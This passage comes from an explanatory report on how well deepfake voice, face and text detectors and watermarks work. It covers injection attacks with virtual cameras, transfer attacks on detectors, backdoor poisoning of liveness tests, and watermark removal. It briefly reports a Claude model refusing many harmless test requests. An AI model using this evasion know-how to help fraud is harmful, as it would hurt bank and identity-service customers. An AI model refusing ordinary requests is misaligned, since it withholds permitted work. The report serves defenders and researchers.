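| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| AASIST3, trained on ASVspoof 5 | 6.3% | 98.4% |

Reality Defender's figures leave out the 17.2% of clips for which it gave no verdict. The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on clean speech from current generators, but a buyer can't assume that every product is. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download performed close to chance.

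Even this test may overstate how well the leading detectors perform. All the genuine clips come from three public collections that speech researchers commonly use, and a detector might have learned to recognise those collections. Podonos has also released versions of the clips that imitate phone calls, the condition that matters most to a bank, but had published no results for them at the time of writing.

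Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 calls to a bank use clones. A detector with an EER of 2.59%, set at the threshold that gives that rate, would flag about 2,590 genuine callers. A detector with the rate ARCAS achieved on ASVspoof 5 would flag about 160, so roughly one flagged call in 17 would be a clone. The bank could ask flagged callers for another proof of identity, which would cost much less than having an analyst investigate each one.

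### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. In tests by Dowerah and colleagues, the openly available detector Nes2NetX had an EER of 0.12% on ASVspoof 2019 but 39.34% on speech from neural codecs. Training data can matter more than model design. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same design had an EER of 3.54% when trained on a large, varied collection and 23.78% when trained on ASVspoof 2019. The system in *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) beat earlier public systems on the Speech DF Arena leaderboard, mainly by using varied sources and altering the training audio in many ways.

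Telephone networks remove high frequencies and compress what remains, which can erase these traces. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested a copy of AASIST trained only on clean recordings. Its EER was about 24% with the codecs used on landlines, 36% with an older mobile codec and 47% on recordings sent over the public telephone network. This copy was already weak, since Dowerah and colleagues measured 11.46% overall for a version of AASIST on the same challenge data. The increase in EER is therefore more informative than the individual figures. The damage isn't inevitable, since ARCAS had an EER of 0.13% on ASVspoof 5 recordings that had passed through a narrowband mobile codec.

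Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. Neural codecs rebuild speech much as many voice generators do and leave similar traces. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that one common way of training detectors on codec-processed speech teaches them to treat those traces as signs of a fake. As phone and messaging services adopt such codecs, a detector trained this way could reject more and more real customers.

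Noise and echo cause further errors. Dowerah and colleagues found that simulated room echo raised the equal error rate (EER) of three leading open detectors by about half. In *DeePen* (2025), background music cut one commercial detector's accuracy from 99% to about 78%. Playing a clone through a loudspeaker into a phone adds the acoustics of the room and both devices. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a test of replayed speech in which detectors without special training had EERs of 38–56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

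Most of the training data is English, and ASVspoof has used only English. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a study of Indian languages in which detectors trained on ASVspoof had equal error rates from 8% to 93%. A rate far above 50% means the detector tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. ARCAS caught nearly all the synthetic speech in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but the test set contained no genuine recordings, so the test couldn't measure how many real speakers the detector would reject. Wang and colleagues cite research in which adding synthetic accented English to the training data reduced the loss of accuracy on other languages.

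### Differences between groups of speakers

An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some customers. *DeepFense* (2026) compared error rates for women and men in detectors trained on one of two collections of recordings. All five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher equal error rates (EERs) for women. The gap was apparently 12.6 percentage points for the worst detector and 7.5 for the most accurate one. Detectors trained on CodecFake, where about 81% of the recordings are of women, had higher error rates for men.

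The researchers conclude that the balance of the training data matters more than the design of the detector. The reversal supports this, although the two collections also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of fakes they contain. These figures probably don't reflect customers' experience exactly, because calculating an EER separately for each group gives each group its own threshold. A bank normally uses one threshold for everyone, so one group might have more genuine callers rejected while another had more clones accepted.

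## Deepfake faces against remote identity checks

Many banks and government services let people prove who they are from home with a photo of an identity document and a recording of their face. As with a bank's voice check, the applicant makes the recording on their own device, and the service has little control over how it is made.

### Document, selfie and liveness test

The applicant first photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document, and software checks it for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video, and a face-matching program compares it with the photo on the document. A liveness test checks for evidence that a living person was in front of the camera. Passive tests only analyse the recording, while active ones also require an action such as smiling or turning the head.

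NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set error limits for each step. A document check may accept at most 10% of forged documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones. A face match may mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject at most 1% of genuine applicants. The service must accept fewer than 7% of the fakes that impostors show to the camera.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products against its own targets. Ten of 16 face-matching systems met all its minimum requirements, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes. Liveness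 tests fell between the two, with only three of six active systems and one of 12 passive systems accepting few enough attacks to meet the department's limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

A deepfake can get past all three steps. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes an attacker who has the victim's document and uses its photo to generate live video of the victim's face. The document is real, the face resembles the photo, and the generated face copies the attacker's movements. NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 does little to stop this attack, because it limits how often a system mistakes one person for another,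 not how often it accepts a face generated to match.

### In front of the camera or in place of it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a photo, a mask or a video on another screen. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fake video into the software in place of the camera's signal. On a computer, the attacker can do this with a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that using one doesn't require breaking into a server or tampering with the network. On a phone, the attacker can modify the device's software or run the identity app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone.

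Many liveness tests look for signs that the camera filmed an object instead of a person, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen. Injected video bypasses the camera, so it has none of these signs. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, who edited the European standard on injection attacks, argues that good liveness tests recognise screens so easily that attackers have a reason to bypass the camera.

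Active tests alone don't solve the problem. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an assessment in which commercial liveness services often checked whether the user performed the right action but not where the video came from. A live face swap passes such a check because the attacker performs the action while the software puts the victim's face over the attacker's.

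*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks in use on adult websites in Europe. Fake media shown to a phone's camera from a second screen succeeded in five of ten attempts, and media fed in through an emulator or a modified phone succeeded more often. With so few attempts the difference is uncertain, and estimating someone's age is easier to fool than matching a face to a document. Still, half the attempts with a screen succeeded, so deployed liveness tests may be weaker than Carta's description of the best ones.

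The usual standard for liveness tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks. It measures the share of attacks that a test accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. A product could score perfectly on both measures and still have no defence against a virtual camera.

The European standards body CEN filled part of this gap in November 2024 with *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), also known as CEN/TS 18099. The standard covers both the fake material and the ways of getting it into the software. Laboratories also test whether the product accepts genuine users. The standard doesn't cover presentation attacks, so a product needs a separate test for those. Another European standard, ETSI TS 119 461, requires independent injection testing for some identity services, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection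 Attacks* (2026). A worldwide standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was still under development in July 2026, according to Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks.

### Reported fraud

In the best-known deepfake fraud, a Hong Kong case that CNN reported in 2024, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. The fraud deceived a person who thought they recognised a colleague. It involved no identity check, so it is not evidence that a fake would pass automated face matching. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators have formally warned financial institutions about video impersonation, but a warning doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

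Figures on how often deepfakes are used in fraud often come from vendors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a fourfold rise between 2023 and 2024 in deepfakes detected in fraud, a figure from Sumsub, which sells identity checks. Such a count can rise because the company gained customers or improved its detector, and it leaves out fakes that went undetected. Tests of deployed services, such as the age checks, are better evidence that injection works, though they can't show how many criminals use it.

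### From laboratory sets to the internet

A service that can't trust the camera can try to detect the fake instead. Many detectors do this almost perfectly on the test sets researchers have long used. To check whether these results held for material people encountered online in 2024, Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists and later the general public could submit suspicious material.

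The researchers ran three open-source detectors for each medium, without retraining them. The table shows their average AUC on the older test sets and the new material, then the results of the best commercial detector as of December 2024.

| Medium | Open-source AUC, older sets | Open-source AUC, 2024 material | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
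| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their individual scores imply a fall of only about 41% for video. These percentages understate the losses, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The detectors lost about 89% of their advantage over guessing on video, 97% on audio and 92% on images.

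The material was probably harder than average, because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. The commercial audio result may be too favourable, because the labels partly depended on the kind of product being tested. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

The paper concludes that no commercial detector matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy it estimates at 90% or more. That estimate is based on how often the labellers agreed with each other, but they could agree and still be wrong. The analysts could also search the web for the original recording, which an identity service can't do with a selfie taken a minute ago.

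Detectors have since improved on this material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 on the images for a continually updated detector. This roughly matches the best commercial product of 2024, but the images were two years old by 2026.

### Videos from current generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 271 genuine videos of people speaking and 2,420 fakes from seven generators, including Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3.1. They tested nine recent academic detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face swaps and animated faces, but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new videos.

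People did somewhat better than one would expect from the paper's title, which ends "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They flagged 52.6% of the fakes as fake, which the researchers describe as barely above chance, but only 24% of the genuine videos. Someone guessing would have flagged both equally often.

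Volunteers' detection rates differed widely between generators. They caught 76.5% of the fakes from Grok Imagine but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from a genuine first frame, which is about how often they flagged real videos as fake. These LTX videos were comparatively easy for three of the detectors, which had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on them. A human reviewer and a detector might therefore catch different fakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that face images from newer models aren't necessarily harder for people to recognise as fake.

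Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found a similar pattern with 16,056 generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators as fake, and 52.9% of those from commercial generators. Seven conventional detectors had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57.

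### Commercial detectors

Neither of these video tests included purpose-built commercial detectors. Deshmukh and colleagues compared five of them with 24 open-source detectors and seven general-purpose AI models on 79 fake and 21 genuine images. They chose difficult images, and 78 of the 100 measured at most 256 pixels on their longer side. The table shows all five commercial products, two of the general-purpose models and DRCT, the open-source detector with the highest AUC.

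| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 99% | 14% |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 84% | 10% |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 35% | 0% |
| Hive | 0.90 | 30% | 0% |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini | 0.70 | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.79 | 35% | 0% |
| DRCT | 0.87 | 35% | 10% |

TruthScan and Hive generally scored fakes higher than genuine images, but missed about two thirds of the fakes because those scores fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more. Neural Defend caught all but one of the fakes it judged, but flagged three of the 21 genuine images. An identity service with that error rate would turn away or delay one honest applicant in seven. With only 21 genuine images, however, the false positive rates are very rough, and even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate above 10%.

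A sharp selfie should be easier to judge than these small images. But a buyer can't tell from this test how the products handle live face swaps from a phone, because those made up only a small part of the set.

### Traces of old generators

Like voice detectors, image and video detectors learn to recognise traces left by the generators in their training data. In an older face swap, one trace might be the boundary where software blended a new face into a real video. A current generator produces the whole scene, so its output has no such boundary.

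Detectors that look for a biological signal can also fail on newer fakes. DeepFakesON-Phys looks for the tiny changes in skin colour that a heartbeat causes. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps from around 2020, but *PulseGuard* (2026) reports that it scored 0.576 on newer fakes that animate a person's whole face.

Shykula and colleagues tested how much of the failure came from old training data. They retrained the design of their best detector on videos from a single new generator. The training videos showed official statements, and the test used the other two types of scene. The table gives the AUC on videos from four commercial generators, none of which supplied training videos.

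| Fakes used for training | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Training the detector on just 71 HunyuanVideo fakes made it accurate on Grok Imagine and Veo videos, so those videos do contain traces that software can find. The same training didn't help with Kling, and training on LTX videos made the detector worse on three of the four generators. A company can't easily predict which new fakes will help its detector catch videos from the next generator.

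Image detectors are just as uneven. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free scored 98.9 out of 100 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On images from two recent generators, it scored 92.9 for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 60.2 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026), Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested 16 detection methods on images from 291 generators and found that the match between training data and test images mattered more than the detector's design. The best method was right 75% of the time.

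Poor image quality removes many of the remaining traces. When *REALIS* (2026) distorted its test images, the average AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.54 for ready-made detectors and from 0.87 to 0.65 for detectors trained on the same collection. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with 337 participants that addressed this weakness. The best entries combined several large models and trained them on degraded images.

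### Attacks aimed at the detector

An attacker can also alter a fake to get it past a detector. Carlini and Farid showed in 2020 that very small changes to an image's pixels could do this, with or without knowledge of the detector. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, lists many later ones.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) considers it largely unrealistic for an attacker to have full knowledge of the detector, because companies rarely reveal how their models work. Attacks that submit many versions of an image and learn from the detector's answers are often impractical too, and an identity service can make them harder by limiting attempts. Transfer attacks are the bigger concern. In these, the attacker develops changes to an image on a stand-in model and then uses them against the real one. According to *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026), the RAID researchers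 found that changes developed on several stand-ins together worked almost as well on other detectors as attacks with full knowledge.

Some newer attacks change the content of the picture, and others imitate natural degradation so that the fake's statistics resemble those of a genuine photo. Neither kind needs added pixel noise, so a filter for unnatural noise would probably miss both.

How the fake reaches the software affects how well these attacks work. A camera filming a fake on a screen may blur away small changes to the pixels. Injection delivers the altered image directly, though later compression could still damage it. Many ordinary fakes already get past detectors, so a criminal may have little need for a specialised attack.

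### Poisoned training images

Training a detector on new images to keep up with new generators also gives attackers a chance to poison its training data. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor in a liveness test. The attacker chooses one face as the trigger, extracts its features with a neural network, and blends them into photos of other living people. The altered photos replace some of the "live" examples in the training data.

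After training, the liveness test accepts a spoof that shows the chosen face but treats other spoofs normally. Its overall accuracy barely changes. The attacker needs no visible pattern because the face is the trigger. However, the experiment let the attacker replace images in the training set, which is much more access than an applicant who submits selfies would have.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in detectors of altered faces. The attack in *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024) keeps the training labels correct, like the backdoor attack on malware detectors described earlier. It was much more effective than previous backdoor methods and showed promise against existing defences. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) uses a combination of uncommon facial features as the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector or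 its original training data, but must add fake images labelled "real" to the training data.

Poisoning doesn't always work. In a student dissertation, *Investigating Robustness of Deepfake Detectors under Feature Collision Data Poisoning Attacks*, Murphy (2024) tried to make three detectors accept one chosen deepfake by adding harmless-looking, correctly labelled images to their training data. The attack had no significant effect on detectors with all layers retrained, but showed some promise on those with only the last layer retrained. Retraining only the last layer is a common way to save computing time, and one of the image detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested consists of a single trained layer on top of a large existing model. This shortcut may make poisoning easier, though the dissertation tested older kinds of network.

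### Checking the device and the camera path

A service can check whether the picture came from a real camera instead of judging the picture itself. NIST requires remote identity services to use technical checks for this, such as detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones. It considers liveness tests useful against injection but not sufficient.

*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a detector that uses no visual information from the video, so a more realistic face swap doesn't help an attacker evade it, though a better-disguised virtual camera might. In the age-check results, emulators and modified phones succeeded more often than a screen, which suggests that services don't always use this kind of detection or that it doesn't always work.

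Motion sensors offer another clue, because someone who takes a selfie moves the phone in a characteristic way that should match what the camera sees. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* presents 375 recordings of this movement from 30 people using a commercial identity service. The researchers also recorded stand-ins for attacks, such as a phone that didn't move, but they acknowledge that these don't fully test injection. An attacker who controls the phone's software might also supply false sensor readings. The next section covers cameras that sign their images, which is meant to make this kind of substitution harder.

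### Random challenges

Asking the user to perform an unpredictable action stops an attacker who has only a prepared video. It would also stop many of the most realistic fakes, because they take far too long to generate in response to an instruction. The open-source generators in the *DF26* test needed 3 to 33 minutes to produce a five-second clip. A live face swap is fast enough, but sudden movements or a hand in front of the face may expose its errors.

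Firc and colleagues tested this with six people, who took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. The attacks used a virtual camera and two face-swap programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session, the participant held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions. The table gives the AUC of the same detector for each type of action.

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
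|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Change expression | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Two actions together | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Averaging the scores from all the actions in a session gave an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.878 for holding still. Some of this gain may have come from having more video to analyse, because nobody held still for as long as the actions took. None of the improvements for a single type of action was large enough to rule out chance.

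Covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect. This might be because the program was using an option that keeps hands in front of the face intact, but the researchers didn't test it with the option off. Services that have long asked users to cover part of their face as a check may need to test whether it still works.

Response time also helped a little in telling genuine users from deepfakes. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732. A strict time limit would therefore stop some attackers but also reject people who are slow to follow instructions.

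The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. If these rates held for 10,000 applicants, 100 of them using face swaps, the system would stop about 97 attackers and reject about 1,100 honest people. The sample is far too small for precise estimates, but a service using such a system would need to give rejected applicants an easy way to try another kind of check.

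### A second channel

A service can also contact the person through a channel separate from the video. Under NIST's rules, it can send a code of at least six digits to a postal address, email address or phone number, and the applicant must then enter the code. The service must also notify the person after a successful identity check and explain how to dispute it. NIST lists both measures among its defences against identity theft.

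Sending the applicant a letter or code doesn't rely on comparing faces, so even a perfect face swap doesn't help an attacker receive it. The protection depends on where the contact details come from. A code sent to a new phone number supplied during the check proves only that the applicant has that phone. A code sent to contact details already on record for the real person is much harder to intercept, though a criminal who has taken over that person's phone number or email account could still receive it.

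The notice gives the victim a chance to report the first fraudulent account, but it can't prevent it. A service that delays large payments until the notice has had time to arrive would limit the damage, but honest new customers would also have to wait.

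## Watermarks and signed records of origin

The detectors described so far look for traces that generators leave by accident in machine-written text, cloned voices and fake faces. With marking, the company that runs a generator deliberately adds a pattern to its output, or a camera signs what it records, so a checker knows what to look for.

A watermark is a pattern in the words, pixels or sound themselves. A signed record accompanies a file and states where the file came from.

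### A secret list of words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple and influential text watermark in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random from candidates with different probabilities. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes how the watermark changes this choice. The preceding tokens and a secret key determine a "green list", which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, such as half. The model raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount δ, then chooses as usual. Each position gets a new list, so the scheme doesn't favour the same words throughout a text.

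Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists. In unmarked text the share of green tokens stays close to γ, as *BiMark* (2025) notes, because membership of each list is random. The checker counts the green tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The result is how many standard deviations the green count is above the average for unmarked text. The table uses γ = 0.5 and a watermark that makes 65% of the words green. It treats each word as one token and assumes that words are green independently of each other.

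| Words | Green words | z | Chance of at least this many in unmarked text | Marked texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.90 | 4% | 31% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.00 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.24 | 0.001% | 98% |

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a high watermark score in a 200-word message. But one in 25 unmarked 40-word messages would score as high, so it is hard to tell whether a short phishing message is watermarked.

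A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. In the simplest version, the generator is allowed to use only green tokens, which can spoil a sentence when the one suitable word isn't green, according to *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024). Raising the green tokens' scores moderately lets the model keep the obvious word, but predictable passages then carry little of the watermark.

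### SynthID and its competitors

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, chooses words by a knockout tournament instead of a green list. The model draws candidate words according to its own probabilities, and a secret key and the preceding words determine which candidate wins. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses a version of it too, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). When Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for unwatermarked answers.

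The method works only where more than one word would fit. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so the key has no effect. Code, factual passages and lightly proofread text therefore carry less of the watermark, as Anthropic acknowledges. This makes a text watermark a poor way to recognise machine-written malware, though comments in the code may carry some of the watermark.

OpenAI released its own watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It limits how much the key can reduce the model's randomness, so that the model still gives varied answers to the same question. On 2 December the French company Mistral published another method. In Mistral's own tests, described in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the detector caught 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain.

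SynthID marks images with an invisible pattern in the pixels. Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

### Signed file histories

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the main standard for signed records, which it calls content credentials. The camera or program that makes a file writes a record of how the file was made and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then signs both with a private key. Later programs can add signed entries for their edits.

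A reader's software checks the signature, recomputes the fingerprint and looks up who issued the signer's certificate. C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list of certificate authorities that meet its requirements, and a second list of services that certify when someone signed a file. These checks can show who signed a record and whether anyone has changed the file since. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA doesn't aim to judge directly whether the content is trustworthy.

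Content credentials can hold much more information than a watermark, but they are easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove them, as can taking a screenshot. OpenAI therefore uses both on its images, with the SynthID watermark as a backup when the credentials are missing.

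### How much editing a mark survives

OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics. In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese science news report.

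The fall is probably this steep partly because each check also depends on the preceding words. If a check involves one word and the four before it, replacing 10% of the words at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the checks intact. Replacing 25% leaves 24%. textGrain may use a different number of preceding words, but any watermark of this type has the same weakness.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out the theoretical limits of detection for long, heavily edited texts. They assumed that in a text of *n* tokens, the share still carrying the mark shrinks in proportion to *n*^−*p*, and the model's freedom of choice at each token shrinks in proportion to *n*^−*q*. For the basic form of textGrain, no detector can work reliably on very long texts if *p* + *q* is above 1/2. For Gumbel-max, the method Mistral's watermark builds on, detection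 is possible if 2*p* + *q* is below 1.

For *q* = 0.2 and a text of 10,000 tokens, textGrain would need about 6% of the tokens to keep the mark, and Gumbel-max about 2.5%, ignoring constant factors. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a more extreme case. The theorem is of little use for emails, which are far too short.

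Deliberate removal is easier than these averages suggest. The United Nations University describes a 2025 attack that rewrites the words the model had the most freedom in choosing, where some watermarks put most of their signal. The attack removed most of the watermark and kept the meaning. Translation can also remove a text watermark, although a translation by Claude gets a new one.

Gowal and colleagues report that a version of the SynthID image watermark offered to partners resisted common changes to images better than the other methods they tested. OpenAI added SynthID to its generated audio on 31 July 2026, but its announcement gives no detection rates for sound that a caller plays through a loudspeaker or sends over a phone line. Those conditions matter for a bank's voice check.

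### Genuine marks on misleading material

A valid watermark can mislead even when nobody has forged it. Claude's watermark shows that the model was probably involved, not that it invented the content, so a genuine threat report translated with Claude will carry the watermark. An attacker could try to discredit a true warning by running it through a generator that watermarks its output, then presenting the watermark as proof of fabrication.

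Watermarks and signed records can also be forged. Researchers have studied "watermark stealing", in which an attacker learns enough about the secret pattern from a model's output to imitate or remove it. Signatures are harder to imitate, but the signing device can have flaws. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes a fault in a Nikon camera that let people combine inauthentic images with authentic photos and still obtain a valid signature. Nikon revoked the certificates. Revocation is the usual remedy, but it can also cast doubt on authentic photos signed with the same certificates.

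If an attacker points a signing camera at a good screen showing a deepfake, even a camera with no faults will correctly sign its recording of the screen.

### Who can check for a mark

A text watermark is useful only to someone who has the key or access to the provider's detector. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm Claude's watermark from outside by asking the model to choose one of four words after different strings of digits. A keyed watermark should shift the choice consistently for each string. The published test found no such shift in the first ten setups on Claude Fable, though it detected SynthID-Text on a local model.

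In a redesigned test, Fable's preference for one word varied by 57 percentage points between strings, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some strings than for others, and an unwatermarked model from another family varied by 59 points. Desyatirikov therefore recorded the planned result as inconclusive. When Anthropic later watermarked the two other Claude models, one of them shifted by the same amount, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation. Such evidence still takes too much work to gather, and is too ambiguous, for a mail provider to build a filter on it.

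Access to the official detectors was still limited in December 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, media, researchers and similar organisations as eligible, plus selected companies that need to check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations. Neither company describes a service for screening incoming mail.

Even with wider access, a filter would have to run every provider's detector, because each provider has its own key, and the false alarms would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text and their errors were independent, the filter would wrongly flag 9.6% of it. At 0.1% each, the total would be about 1%. Access is better for images and audio, since OpenAI offers a public checking tool and an interface that other software can use.

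### Adoption by late 2026

Text watermarks spread quickly in the second half of 2026. By 3 December, Anthropic listed 19 models whose text it watermarks, and it applies the marks worldwide. Six older models may not mark text reliably if a user changes certain settings that control word choice. OpenAI began a more limited rollout in October. It planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU by default within weeks, while business customers elsewhere had to turn marking on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

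Camera makers have had longer to adopt content credentials. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). After two weeks of using a browser extension that displays credentials, PetaPixel called it mostly useless because so few parts of the system worked together.

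Coverage has since improved. Wondrasek, in *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, reports support in consumer phones, broadcast cameras and major social platforms, but warns that signing a file is only the first step. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. A platform that supports the standard may still not preserve the record when someone uploads a file, or show it to viewers.

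### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main reason for the recent rush to adopt watermarks and signed records of origin. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes and some published AI text. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

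Systems already on the market before that date got more time to add machine-readable marks. The short BriefTea news digest *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reports duties taking effect on 2 December 2026. This is probably when the extra time ended, because new systems had been covered since August.

The Commission published the related code of practice on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata.

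The code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, from marking. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. The exemption makes statistical sense, but it covers many phishing emails, including all those that Afane and colleagues took from one collection.

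### Why a missing mark proves nothing

An attacker can choose a generator that adds no mark. People who run an open model on their own computers control how it picks words, so they can skip the watermarking step. A face-swap program on the attacker's computer need not mark its video either, and a law that binds companies does little to control a criminal's own software. OpenAI's checking tool gives no definite answer when it finds no mark in an image. A filter that treated unmarked items as genuine would let through fakes from attackers who took care to avoid marks.

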